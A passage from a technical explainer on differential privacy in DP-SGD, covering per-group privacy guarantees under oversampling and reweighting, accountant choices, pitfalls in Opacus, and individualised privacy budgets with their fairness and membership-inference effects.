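ln(1 + p(e^ε(1/p) − 1)),

where ε(1/p) is the loss at that weight. A smaller p makes the record less likely to take part but increases its weight when it does. Fay and colleagues argue that a record with weight w should count like w copies of itself, which makes ε(w) proportional to w. The larger weight then outweighs the lower probability. Take a record whose loss is 0.1 when it always takes part with weight 1. At p = 0.1 its loss is 0.16, and at p = 0.01 it is 5.4.

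The same thing happens in the two-group example. With balanced batches, the sampling rates are 0.0047 for group A and 0.0427 for group B. To cancel this imbalance, the developer multiplies A's clipped gradients by 1.8 and B's by 0.2. With σ = 2 and the noise standard deviation still at 2C, the privacy loss from one step at order 2 is about 0.000028 for a record in A and 0.000018 for a record in B. The majority group, A, is now more exposed even though its records are sampled less often. Without the weights, B's privacy loss was 81 times A's.

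These weights also return B's total influence to its original level, because 256 records with a weight of 0.2 count as much as about 51 with a weight of 1. The method estimates B's gradient more precisely because it uses more records.

Fay and colleagues use their formula to choose the smallest expected sample that keeps every record's privacy loss under a set limit. The records with the highest potential privacy loss get high sampling probabilities and small weights. As with DP-IS-SGD, each record's probability may depend only on that record. They tested the method on k-means clustering, not neural network training. In tests on eight datasets, it gave better results than uniform sampling for the same sample size and ε.

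*DPIS* (2022) uses inverse weights in DP-SGD. It samples each record with probability proportional to the length of its gradient, then divides the gradient by that probability, so every selected gradient has the same length. Records with longer gradients still enter more batches.

### Repeated records

Copying records is another way to give them more weight. To match group A's 54,000 records, the developer needs nine copies of every record in group B, including the original, so removing one person means removing all nine copies.

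Rosenblatt and colleagues state that copying multiplies both ε and δ by the number of copies. This is too optimistic for δ in general, because the group-privacy rule multiplies δ by k·e^(kε) for k copies. The rule can also fail in practice. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, gives an example with 2,000 steps, a sampling rate of 1/100 and σ = 1, where a widely used software library returned an infinite ε for nine or more records.

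Ganesh's own method looks at each step directly. The number of copies that enter a batch follows a binomial distribution, and the sensitivity at that step is C times this number. At order 2, the cost of a step is

ln E[exp(S·S′/σ²)],

where S and S′ are two independent draws of the number of copies in the batch. With a single copy, this reduces to the formula from the previous section.

After copying, the dataset has 108,000 records, and each copy is sampled at a rate of 512/108,000, or 0.0047. The formula gives a privacy loss of 0.000523 for nine copies, compared with 0.000517 for a single copy drawn nine times as often. If the developer accounts for copying correctly, its privacy loss is only about 1% higher, because several copies seldom land in the same batch at this sampling rate. The gap widens with less noise and at higher orders.

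SMOTE, a popular alternative to copying, creates artificial records at random points between a minority record and one of its nearest neighbours. One real record can be a neighbour of many others and so affect many artificial ones. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculate that for data with 25 features, five neighbours and one new record per minority record, training at ε = 1 gives a guarantee of only ε = 213. They recommend first fitting a differentially private generator to the data, from which the developer can draw any number of minority records without further privacy loss.

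Repetition also matters for large language models. *VaultGemma* (2025) is Google's technical report on a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD from the start. It gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. Before forming the sequences, the developers sampled documents from each source according to a weight that reflected its quality. A document could appear up to seven times, though the limit was below three for most sources. The guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate units.

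If each of a document's seven copies fell within its own sequence, the standard rule would give the whole document ε = 14 and δ of about 0.0009. A tighter calculation wouldn't bring ε back near 2 at the original δ, because Ganesh treats k times the single-record ε as a lower limit for k records at that δ. Documents from the favoured sources therefore have weaker protection than those that appear once, even though every sequence has the same guarantee. The developers tested about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation.

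### Averages over a group

Dividing by group size is also a form of weighting. If a developer averages the clipped gradients within each group and then weights the averages equally, one record in a typical batch can move group B's average by C/51 but group A's by only C/461. When the average is taken over the full group, one record moves it by an amount proportional to 1/n_g.

Rosenblatt and colleagues analyze a simple classifier that needs a private mean for each of two classes. Every value lies between −R and R, so replacing one record can change a class mean by up to 2R/n_g, where n_g is the number of records in the class. To give both classes the same guarantee, they add noise in proportion to that amount, and the error due to privacy grows roughly in proportion to the class imbalance. With classes of 54,000 and 6,000 records, the smaller class gets nine times as much noise. Adding equal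 noise to both means would instead make the smaller class's privacy loss 81 times as large as the larger class's.

The order of operations matters here too. To estimate each group's average loss, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues sample the same fraction of every group, add the same amount of noise to each group's summed loss, and only then divide by the number of records. Every record gets the same protection, but the estimate for the small group is noisier.

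Two results from outside SGD show how strongly group size and unequal weights can affect privacy. Both use a single number, v, to measure privacy loss, where the RDP privacy loss at every order α is at most αv.

The first concerns survey estimates. Das and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation*, study statistics for small areas, such as a local poverty rate. Each respondent has a survey weight, and the direct estimate for an area is a weighted average. Changing one person's answer can move it by at most

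(largest weight / average weight) / number of respondents.

A statistical model then combines the areas, and the agency publishes a random draw from the model's result, which acts as the noise. No sampling takes place at this stage, so v grows with the square of the sensitivity. Doubling the ratio of the largest weight to the average quadruples the loss if all else is equal. Rescaling all the weights doesn't change the ratio, so it doesn't affect the loss.

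For poverty rates in 2,462 areas of the United States, the median ratio was 6.9 and the median v was 0.048. With equal weights, the median v would have been 0.0009. The number of respondents alone showed no clear relation to v, partly because areas with more respondents also tended to have more unequal weights. Once Das and Drechsler accounted for the weights, larger samples brought more protection.

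Small samples and unequal weights together gave the worst results. In a survey of smoking in Washington state, one area had 42 respondents and a weight ratio of 10.4, so a single answer could move its direct estimate by 25 percentage points. Its v was 17.4, which corresponds to an ε of about 46. All these figures assume that the survey weights are fixed and that the model's variance estimates reveal no private information, a limitation that Das and Drechsler acknowledge.

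The second result concerns private histograms, which publish the number of records in each group. Fitzsimons (2026), in *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, asks how much extra protection large groups can have if the error may grow in proportion to the count. His method adds normal noise to the logarithm of the count plus one, then converts the result back. One person changes a large count by a smaller proportion than a small count, so the same noise on the logarithmic scale hides that person better. In the simplest version, the privacy loss for a count of n is

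v(n) = ln²(1 + 1/n) / (2σ²),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise on the logarithmic scale.

Suppose the publisher accepts an average error of about 10% for large counts, which corresponds to σ = 0.126. For n = 10, ln(1.1) is 0.0953 and v is about 0.29. For n = 1,000, ln(1.001) is 0.0010 and v is about 0.00003. At δ = 0.00001, ε is about 3.9 for someone in the group of 10 and 0.04 for someone in the group of 1,000. The larger group is 100 times the size, and its v is smaller by a factor of about 9,100, close to 100² = 10,000.

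Fitzsimons also proves that no method with a fixed relative error below 100% can make v fall faster than 1/n². With that accuracy, readers can usually use the published number to tell a count of n from one that is larger by some fixed proportion. Datasets with those two counts differ by a number of records proportional to n. Changing k records multiplies the limit on v by at most k², so if v fell faster than 1/n², the two counts would become impossible to tell apart as n grew. For groups of 6,000 and 54,000, Fitzsimons's method gives the smaller group a v about 81 times that of the larger group, the same ratio as for the two class means with equal noise.

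## Computing a separate guarantee for each group

Sampling rates, weights and clipping bounds affect a record's guarantee by changing how often the record enters a batch and how far it can move the gradient sum relative to the noise. Privacy accountants already take both quantities as inputs, so the developer can compute a guarantee for each group by running the accountant once per group instead of once for the whole dataset.

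### The procedure

Let C_g be the clipping bound for group g and w_g any weight that the code applies after clipping. The group's effective noise multiplier is then

σ_g = (standard deviation of the noise) / (w_g·C_g).

In standard DP-SGD this is just σ. The calculation has five steps:

1. Pick a group g, and let neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one record from that group.
2. Find the group's sampling rate q_g and effective noise multiplier σ_g.
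3. Compute the RDP loss of one training step at many orders α, and multiply each by T. If the settings follow a schedule fixed in advance, add up the losses of the individual steps instead.
4. Convert each total to ε at the chosen δ, and keep the smallest.
5. Repeat for the other groups. Report one ε per group, and the largest as the guarantee for the whole dataset.

The other groups' rates and weights don't enter the calculation, because their records behave in the same way in both neighbouring datasets.

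For step 3, TensorFlow's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* (2021) contains the general version of the order-2 formula. When α is a whole number, one step costs

1/(α − 1) · ln Σ binom(α, i)·(1 − q)^(α−i)·q^i·exp(i(i − 1)/(2σ²)),

where i runs from 0 to α and binom(α, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from α. For step 4, the code converts a total RDP loss ρ with the same tighter formula that Boenisch and colleagues use:

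ε = ρ + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(αδ)/(α − 1).

With balanced batches, group B has q_B = 256/6,000 and σ_B = 2. At order 4, each step adds 0.00106 to the privacy loss, for a total of 5.30 over 5,000 steps. Converting to ε adds 3.09, which gives an ε of 8.4. For group A, the best order is 23, where the total is 0.38 and the conversion adds 0.34, which gives an ε of 0.72.

Each group needs its own search over orders. Order 14 is best under uniform sampling, but it would give group B an ε of about 22.

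### The two-group example, completed

A shortcut gives similar figures without a search. The privacy loss of the whole run is the sum of 5,000 small random amounts, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is close to normally distributed. The run then reveals about as much as a single noisy measurement that the record shifts by μ_g standard deviations, where

μ_g = q_g·√(T(exp(1/σ²) − 1)).

With σ = 2 and T = 5,000, the square root is 37.7. The group's total RDP loss at order 2 is almost exactly μ_g², so the shortcut in effect extrapolates from that one order.

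To turn μ into ε, we can use the exact formula for a single noisy measurement, which Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, state in terms of the noise. In terms of μ it reads

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε·Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Solving for ε at δ = 0.00001 gives the following.

| | Sampling rate | μ | ε, shortcut | ε, RDP |
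|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, uniform sampling | 0.0085 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Group A, balanced batches | 0.0047 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Group B, balanced batches | 0.0427 | 1.61 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

Balancing the batches roughly halves ε for group A and multiplies it by six for group B. If an attacker wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training data as members, the values of μ imply that the attacker can correctly flag at most about 2% of the training records under uniform sampling. With balanced batches, the limit is 1.6% for group A and 24% for group B.

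The shortcut also works for weights applied after clipping if σ_g replaces σ. With balanced batches and the weights that cancel the difference in sampling rates (1.8 for A and 0.2 for B), σ_A is about 1.1 and σ_B is 10. ε is then about 1.4 for group A and 1.1 for group B, so A's guarantee is only slightly weaker than B's.

### What each accountant guarantees

The shortcut is an approximation, not a bound, because a sum of 5,000 terms is only roughly normal. The true distribution has a slightly heavier tail on the side that matters for privacy. The saddle-point method accounts for this asymmetry and gives finer estimates of 0.65 for group A, 1.24 for uniform sampling and 7.75 for group B. To two decimals, the shortcut gives 0.64, 1.22 and 7.66, so it slightly overstates privacy in all three cases.

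The errors are small here, but the formula does not bound them. Opacus, Meta's library for training PyTorch models with DP-SGD, includes an accountant of this kind and warns that it "can underestimate privacy expenditure." The accountant also stops with an error if the noise or the sampling rate changes during training.

An RDP accountant gives a true upper bound on ε if training matches its assumptions. The bound is loose because the conversion to ε uses only one order at a time. In the two-group example it overstates ε by about 10%, but the gap can be much wider. Chua and colleagues found an ε of 3.43 with RDP and 1.96 with a numerical accountant, using σ = 0.5, 10,000 steps, a sampling rate of 1/10,000 and δ = 0.000001.

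Numerical accountants work with the whole distribution of the privacy loss. They divide it into narrow bins, combine the distributions from all the steps, and track the rounding error. This can give an almost exact upper bound. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* introduced its own specialised accountant in 2016, but developers can now use existing numerical ones, and Opacus runs one by default. They are the best choice for published figures. The shortcut is more useful for planning, when a developer wants to see quickly how a new sampling rate would affect each group's guarantee.

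Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting μ instead of ε, since a single μ describes a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. They compute μ with a numerical accountant rather than the central limit theorem, so it is a valid bound. A table with one such μ per group would be compact and let readers calculate the limits on an attacker.

### Hiding which group a record belongs to

So far, two datasets have been neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. This definition protects the entire record, including its group, because an observer can't easily tell whether the record was in the data. A definition that only allows replacing a record with another from the same group protects less, because its guarantee doesn't cover group membership.

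Suppose instead that an observer knows a person is in the data and wants to learn whether they belong to group A or group B. We can compare these two cases by removing the person's record from A and then adding a record to B. *Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling* (Bun, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) shows that when δ = 0, the guarantee for this change is the sum of the two groups' ε values. When δ is positive, the sum needs a correction. With the shortcut, we add the μ values instead, which gives 1.79 in the two-group example, or an ε of about 8.7. The strong guarantee for group A therefore does little to hide which of the two groups a member of A belongs to.

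Unequal sampling rates also make replacement harder to analyse. The usual proof pairs up the random choices made on the two datasets, so that the resulting samples differ by at most one replaced record. If the old and new records have the same sampling rate, one coin flip can decide whether to include either. If their rates differ, sometimes only one of them is included. The samples then have different sizes, so neither is a one-record replacement of the other.

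Dong and Ge (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy*, knew of no earlier work that handled unequal sampling under replacement. They solve the problem by putting a blank placeholder wherever a record isn't sampled, so the dataset keeps its size and the two versions still differ in one position. They developed the method for estimating means, but DP-SGD has something similar built in, because a record outside the batch adds zero to the gradient sum. The developer should therefore divide the sum by a fixed number such as 512, since dividing by the actual batch size would bring back the problem of unequal sizes.

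Publishing a separate ε for each group doesn't in itself reveal who belongs to which group, although publishing a list of individual records with their guarantees would. Boenisch and colleagues point out that only the party training the model needs to know each record's privacy settings, and they advise adding noise before releasing any information about those settings.

### Quotas that depend on the data

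As with DP-IS-SGD, the sampling rates must not depend on the private data. Even a small dependence can be surprisingly harmful when the developer fills quotas instead of drawing each record independently.

Bun and colleagues study stratified sampling, in which a statistical agency divides a population into groups and samples each one separately. In a common version, the agency fixes the total sample size and gives each group a quota proportional to its share of the population. Adding one person changes the population total and therefore every group's share. If the agency simply rounds the quotas to whole numbers, several of them can change at once. With k groups, an analysis that satisfies ε-differential privacy on a fixed sample may satisfy only kε-differential privacy after this kind of sampling.

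In DP-SGD, if one person's data changed a quota, another person's gradient would also enter or leave the batch. The gradient sum could then change by several times the clipping bound C, but the privacy accounting only covers a change of up to C.

Bun and colleagues report that a better rounding method, the one used to divide US House seats among the states, limits the total change in the quotas to 2 under mild assumptions. They also conjecture that rounding up or down at random would let sampling strengthen privacy again. The simplest solution is to draw each record independently at a constant rate for its group, since sampling then strengthens every group's guarantee.

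A fixed quota of 256 records from each group avoids the rounding problem, but the sampling rate, 256/n_g, still depends on the group's size. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues can use exact quotas because replacing a record with another from the same group never changes n_g. Their guarantee treats the group sizes as known.

The standard calculation also relies on each record entering the batch independently of the others, which isn't the case for methods that choose one group per batch. In an example from Bun and colleagues, an analyst flips a coin to choose between two clusters of people and publishes a noisy count of the chosen one, with ε = 1 for the count alone. If the two clusters give indistinguishable results, the coin flip lowers ε to 0.62. If one cluster is nearly empty and the other is large, the published count reveals which one the analyst chose, and ε stays close to 1.

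### Weights that change during training

Methods that adjust the weights based on each group's loss use private records to calculate that loss. If the developer used exact losses, one record could change everyone else's sampling rates, which the per-group calculation doesn't account for.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use only noisy losses, so the new weights count as part of the algorithm's private output and later steps may depend on them. Updating the weights has a privacy cost of its own. If the algorithm updates them every k steps, the total at a given order is

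T × (cost of one model update) + ⌊T/k⌋ × (cost of one weight update),

where ⌊T/k⌋ is T/k rounded down.

This formula requires a limit on the privacy loss from a model update that holds whatever the weights are. Without one, the developer can't calculate a guarantee for group B before training, because B's sampling rate could vary between runs. A cap on the weights would provide such a limit, but Cairney-Leeming and colleagues instead adjust the clipping bounds to keep the privacy loss constant.

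### Shuffled batches

Code that shuffles the data into equal batches doesn't match the standard analysis. Chua and colleagues show that the difference can be large, although developers have often assumed that it was negligible.

For a single pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = 0.000001 and σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. Shuffling's ε is almost the same as without shuffling, where ε is about 11. With σ = 1.3 instead, ε is below 0.031 with independent sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

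The equal batch sizes cause the problem. Suppose an attacker knows every record except one, and all the known records have the same gradient. Any batch made up only of known records then has a predictable sum, so the attacker can look for the batch that doesn't match. When records enter batches independently, the batch size varies, which helps hide the unknown record.

Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling has a smaller δ than independent sampling when ε is large enough. But a developer can't rely on this, because shuffling has the larger δ at many of the ε values that people report. *Scalable DP-SGD*, a follow-up by Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, found substantial gaps between the two methods over several passes through the data as well.

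Balanced batches with exactly 256 shuffled records from each group would have the same weakness within each group. Running the accountant separately with sampling rates of 256/54,000 and 256/6,000 would give two figures for a different algorithm from the one the developer ran.

*Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* describes two practical alternatives. One samples independently from datasets too large to fit in memory. The other, Balls-and-Bins, puts each record into one randomly chosen batch per pass and lets the batch sizes vary. It is almost as easy to implement as shuffling, and its privacy is similar to or better than that of independent sampling. *Efficient privacy loss accounting for subsampling and random allocation* provides an accountant for schemes like Balls-and-Bins, in which each record takes part a fixed number of times. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling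 based on Random Allocation* (2026) derives upper and lower limits on what an attacker can achieve against such schemes. It also notes that almost all earlier work on accounting for DP-SGD assumes independent sampling.

### What libraries do with a weighted sampler

In PyTorch, developers usually balance batches with WeightedRandomSampler, which draws records with probabilities proportional to weights they choose. A developer who passes a data loader with this sampler to Opacus can get two quite different results, depending on one setting.

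By default, Opacus replaces the developer's sampler with its own. The new loader keeps the properties of the original "except for sampling mechanism" and draws every record independently at the same rate. In the two-group example, the reported ε of about 1.2 would be correct for everyone, but the batches would no longer be balanced. The developer might conclude that oversampling doesn't help group B, even though no oversampling took place.

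The developer can keep the weighted sampler by setting `poisson_sampling=False`. The documentation for Opacus' *Privacy Engine* cautions that this doesn't fit the accountant's assumptions, but adds that it "can be a good approximation" when independent sampling isn't feasible. The approximation is bad with a weighted sampler because Opacus still gives the accountant a single sampling rate, equal to 1 divided by the number of batches in a pass. If the developer draws 60,000 records per pass, as is usual, the accountant reports about 1.2 for everyone, although group B's records enter batches five times as often as that rate implies. WeightedRandomSampler also draws with replacement by default, so the same record can appear twice in a batch and change the sum by 2C.

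A different problem arises when the number of draws per pass doesn't match the size of the dataset. *Fix sample_rate calculation with WeightedRandomSampler* (MN-NR, 2026) describes a dataset of 100,000 records with 128 draws per pass and batches of 16. That makes eight batches, so Opacus uses a sampling rate of 1/8. MN-NR argues that the correct rate is 16/100,000, or 0.00016, and proposes giving the accountant that rate.

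This diagnosis seems wrong for the default setting. The replacement sampler also takes its rate from the number of batches, so it would draw each record with probability 1/8, giving an average batch of 12,500 records. The high ε would then be accurate, and the error would be in the sampler. Correcting only the accountant's rate would make the reported ε far too low.

PeterCheng asked on PyTorch's forum whether it was possible to oversample a small class and then train with Opacus. The answer was yes, but the ε for the oversampled records had to be computed with their higher sampling rate. Opacus leaves this per-group calculation to the developer. TensorFlow's accounting code also takes one sampling rate at a time, so it is easy to call once per group. Its separate function for fixed-size batches assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record and that the dataset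 size is public.

Even with the right rates, the division at the end of each step can weaken the guarantee. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) examines this step in Opacus, which by default divides the noisy gradient sum by the expected batch size, calculated from the number of records and rounded down. At some dataset sizes, removing one record lowers this divisor by 1 and slightly rescales the entire update, including the noise. In a model with millions of parameters, an observer could measure that change in the noise quite precisely. An earlier audit of Opacus on a small dataset found leakage equivalent to an ε of about 2.5 where the accountant reported 1.2. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* finds that on large datasets, too, the guarantee can be significantly weaker than reported.

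Sampling at different rates takes only a small change to the code. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) extends Opacus's sampler to accept a list with one probability per record, and draws each record independently. For the two-group example, the list would contain 256/54,000 for every record in A and 256/6,000 for every record in B. The developer would fix these rates and the divisor of 512 in advance, then run the accountant once for each rate.

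## Giving groups different privacy budgets on purpose

Oversampling or reweighting a small group produces unequal guarantees as a side effect, but a developer can also set them on purpose because people differ in how much privacy they want. Boenisch and colleagues cite studies that sort people into three broad groups, with strong, average and weak demands for privacy. If the developer can offer only one ε, it has to be the smallest anyone asks for, so the whole dataset gets the noise that the most cautious person needs.

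### Individualised differential privacy

Individualised differential privacy gives every record its own ε, called its budget, before training starts. Records with the same budget form a budget group. The guarantee is the same as a group-wise one, except that people's choices define the groups.

An algorithm with an ordinary guarantee of ε = 1 also satisfies individual budgets of 1, 2 and 3, but an algorithm built for those budgets has an ordinary guarantee of only ε = 3, the weakest of the three.

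The definition protects a person's data but not their choice of budget. Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, explain why it can't easily protect both. Suppose neighbouring datasets could differ in both a person's data and their budget, and the stricter of the two budgets applied. We could then get from any dataset to its neighbour in two steps, first replacing the record with one that has the strictest budget in the dataset, ε*, and then replacing that with the neighbour's record. The privacy loss at each step is at most ε*, so with δ = 0 everyone would have a guarantee of 2ε*, and looser budgets would hardly reduce the noise.

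### Sample and Scale

Boenisch and colleagues adapt DP-SGD to individual budgets in two ways. Their Sample method gives each budget group its own sampling rate:

1. Find the noise multiplier that ordinary DP-SGD would need for the strictest budget at the uniform rate q, which is the batch size divided by N.
2. At that noise level, find the sampling rate at which each group would use up its budget in exactly T steps. Groups with looser budgets get rates above q, so the expected batch is too large.
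3. Lower the noise multiplier slightly and recalculate the rates, which all fall.
4. Repeat until the average rate over all records is q again.

Scale samples everyone at rate q and varies the clipping bound:

1. For each budget group p, find the noise multiplier σ_p that would meet its budget at rate q.
2. Average 1/σ_p over all records. The inverse of that average is the shared noise multiplier, σ_scale.
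3. Clip the group's gradients to C_p = C·σ_scale/σ_p, and add noise with standard deviation σ_scale·C to the sum.

Scale gives each group p its own clipping bound C_p because DP-SGD adds noise once per batch and can't add a different amount for each record. The clipping bounds average C, and each group's effective noise multiplier is σ_scale·C/C_p, which equals σ_p.

With enough noise, the total RDP loss at order α is at most

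2αT·q_p²/σ² for Sample, and 2αT·q²/σ_p² for Scale.

In the two-group example, suppose that group A wants ε = 1 and group B accepts ε = 3. The shortcut formula from the previous section gives these approximate settings:

| | Noise | Sampling rate, A | Sampling rate, B | Clipping bound, A | Clipping bound, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 for all | 2.36C | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | C | C |
| Sample | 2.05C | 0.0073 | 0.0196 | C | C |
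| Scale | 2.10C | 0.0085 | 0.0085 | 0.89C | 1.98C |

The noise falls by only 11 to 13%, because just a tenth of the records have the looser budget.

Both methods calculate their settings from the number of people at each budget, so the developer should use public or noisy counts, as with DP-IS-SGD.

### What the looser budgets buy

To test the methods, Boenisch and colleagues randomly assigned the training records to three privacy budgets: ε = 1 for 34% of them, ε = 2 for 43% and ε = 3 for 23%. The baseline was DP-SGD with ε = 1 for every record. The table shows average test accuracy over ten runs on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles).

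| | DP-SGD | Sample | Scale | Sample with DP-SGD's training settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| SVHN | 83.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 57.9% | 58.0% | 54.9% |

More than half of the new methods' gain on CIFAR-10 came from retuning settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. With the baseline's settings, the gain was about 2 percentage points instead of 5.

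People with strict budgets benefited too. In an MNIST test where 54% of the records had ε = 1, Sample's model reached 97.4% accuracy on those records, compared with 96.6% when all records had ε = 1. Their stated guarantee was the same in both cases, but the model learned more from the other records.

A simpler option is to drop the people with the strictest privacy budgets and train on the rest. In the first MNIST test, leaving out the records with ε = 1 and training on the others at ε = 2 gave 97.6% accuracy, which is about four-fifths of the gain that Sample made over DP-SGD. When the strict group made up 54% of the data, dropping it gave 97.1% accuracy, which is less than half of Sample's gain.

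Cyffers and Ziani analyse this option for a simpler task, estimating a mean. Their threshold method uses a single ε, discards the data of everyone whose budget is stricter, and applies that ε to everyone else. They compare it with the best personalised weighted average, in which each person's weight is proportional to their ε up to a cap. The threshold method's mean squared error is at most twice as large when some of the data is public, and at most four times as large with two private budget levels. With m levels and n people, it is larger by at most a factor of m² or (1 + log₂ n)², whichever is smaller.

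A factor of four is substantial, equivalent to having four times as much data, but gaps that large need an unusual mix of budgets. In the worst case for many levels, each level has twice as many people as the one before and half the ε. For a mean over the 60,000 records, with budgets of 1 and 3, privacy noise at ε = 1 accounts for only about 0.01% of the squared error, so personalisation can barely reduce that error.

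Neural networks leave more room for improvement, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter at every step. Cyffers and Ziani conjecture that their conclusion extends beyond estimating means. The threshold method removes the people who care most about privacy from the data. The model may then serve people like them badly, which the method's average error doesn't show.

### How other people's budgets affect one person

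Because Sample has to keep the average sampling rate at q, each person's rate depends on the privacy budgets everyone else chooses. If groups A and B both choose ε = 3, the noise multiplier is about 1.06 and the record of someone in group B enters about 43 of the 5,000 batches. If group A chooses 1 instead, the noise multiplier is about 2.05 and the same record enters about 98. The person's stated guarantee is ε = 3 at δ = 0.00001 in both cases.

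The same shift appears in Boenisch and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10. When the share of people with ε = 1 rises from 34% to 54%, the noise multiplier rises from 1.97 to 2.30, and the sampling rate for people with ε = 3 rises from 0.031 to 0.037.

The extra noise offsets the extra batches at the stated ε and δ, but not necessarily at other points on the curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Two algorithms can satisfy the same pair and still differ greatly in what an attacker can achieve. Suppose one algorithm publishes a person's full record with probability 0.08 and otherwise reveals nothing about it, while another adds just enough Gaussian noise to satisfy ε = 2 at δ = 0.08. The first algorithm also satisfies that pair. An attacker's advantage is the largest possible gap between the share of members correctly flagged and the share of non-members wrongly flagged. It is 0.08 for the first algorithm and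 about 0.48 for the second. Neither is safer in every respect, because the first lets an attacker identify 8% of members with certainty, which the second never does.

*Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) shows that Sample leaves people open to differences of this kind. For a record with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹², an attacker's greatest possible advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on everyone else's budgets. It was highest when most other people had much stricter budgets. These values were calculated for 50,000 records, batches of 128 and five passes through the data.

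Stricter budgets for other people can increase a record's typical privacy loss, even though they add noise. When other people's budgets are loose, the noise is low, so the record is conspicuous in any batch it enters. A δ of 10⁻¹² restricts even extremely rare outcomes, including an unlucky run of conspicuous appearances, so the record can enter only a few batches and usually leaves little trace. When other people's budgets are strict, the record enters many batches but is faint in each one. Extreme outcomes are then much rarer, so the same limit allows a larger typical loss. If the privacy loss were exactly normally distributed, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻¹² would allow an advantage of about 0.42, close to the top of the range. In the two-group example, the loss is nearly normal whichever budget group A chooses, so the effect there would be small.

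Kaiser and colleagues then measured the effect with a membership inference attack that compares models trained with and without a given record. They trained 512 models to calibrate the attack and tested ten combinations of dataset and budgets, varying the share of records with the stricter budget. Records became easier to detect as that share grew in every combination except the full MNIST dataset with budgets of 4 and 16. With Scale, the effect was about ten times smaller, which supports the view that the changing sampling rates caused most of the effect.

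A developer whose contract sets only a maximum ε for each person could exploit this dependence by giving one target the maximum and everyone else a much stricter budget. A group of contributors could do the same by agreeing to ask for strict budgets. Neither approach would break anyone's stated guarantee. Kaiser and colleagues trained 256,000 models on credit-card default data to test the developer's version, with 1,000 targets at ε = 32. When they lowered everyone else's ε from 32 to 4, 62% of the targets became easier to detect.

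In these experiments, Kaiser and colleagues used small models and a δ of 10⁻¹², which they chose partly because it makes the effect easier to measure. In one of their comparisons, the possible advantage varied by 0.16 at that δ and by 0.07 at δ = 0.001. But very small values are also used in practice, such as VaultGemma's δ of about 10⁻¹⁰.

As a remedy, Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to the guarantee. A person's trade-off curve gives the attacker's lowest possible miss rate at each false-alarm rate, and the new number limits how far the whole curve may move from the one under DP-SGD with the same ε and δ for everyone. If Sample would exceed this limit, the developer could change the mix of budgets by adding public data with a chosen budget, or switch to Scale, where a person's sampling rate and effective noise multiplier don't depend on other people's budgets. The developer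 could also keep Sample but fix the noise multiplier without looking at the budgets. Each person's sampling rate would then depend only on their own budget, but the batch size would vary with the mix.

### Worse models for people with strict budgets

Boenisch and colleagues' main tests assigned budgets at random, so people with strict budgets had data much like everyone else's. The model could learn the patterns in their data from other people's data. This fails when people with similar data choose similar budgets, for instance if patients with a stigmatised disease all ask for strong protection.

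In another test, they gave one CIFAR-10 class its own budget and kept the other nine at ε = 2. Accuracy on the first class they tried was 68% with ε = 3, 55% with ε = 2 and 26% with ε = 1. On the worst-affected class, it fell from 53% to 33% to 7% over the same budgets. Accuracy on the other classes rose by only a few points as the chosen class's budget became stricter.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, explain why this happens even when all groups are the same size. Sample puts fewer gradients from the strict group into each batch, and Scale makes its gradients shorter. Either way, the looser group has more influence on each step. Let R be the ratio of the looser group's influence to the strict group's, where influence is sampling rate times group size times clipping bound. Let θ be the angle between the two groups' total gradients. With a small enough learning rate, both groups'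 losses are sure to fall on average if

1 + R·cos θ

exceeds a positive threshold that depends on the problem. Otherwise, the strict group's loss may rise. For two equally large groups with budgets of 1 and 3, R is about 2.7 under Sample, and the expression is negative once the angle exceeds about 112 degrees.

The developer can't give the strict group's gradients more weight without exceeding that group's privacy budget, and shrinking all of the looser group's gradients would discard useful information. INO-SGD instead ranks the records in each batch by their loss. It keeps gradients from high-loss records at their full clipped length and shrinks those from the lowest-loss records, which the model has already learned fairly well.

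Adding one record can change other records' positions in the ranking, so INO-SGD shrinks gradients only within a tail of fixed length at the bottom. A new record in this tail pushes some of the others towards full weight, but its own gradient shrinks enough to compensate. Tian and colleagues prove that the total change never exceeds the new record's own clipping bound, so the method uses up budgets at the same rate as Sample or Scale. This bound would not hold if the algorithm kept a fixed number of records with the highest losses, because a new record could push another out and change the sum by as much as their two clipping bounds combined.

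In tests of INO-SGD, each data owner held different classes of images. The method raised accuracy by about 10% for owners with stricter budgets, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, some of the improvement came with lower accuracy for owners with looser budgets. The method also favours any record that is hard for the model to learn, whatever budget its owner chose.

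### Individual budgets in federated learning

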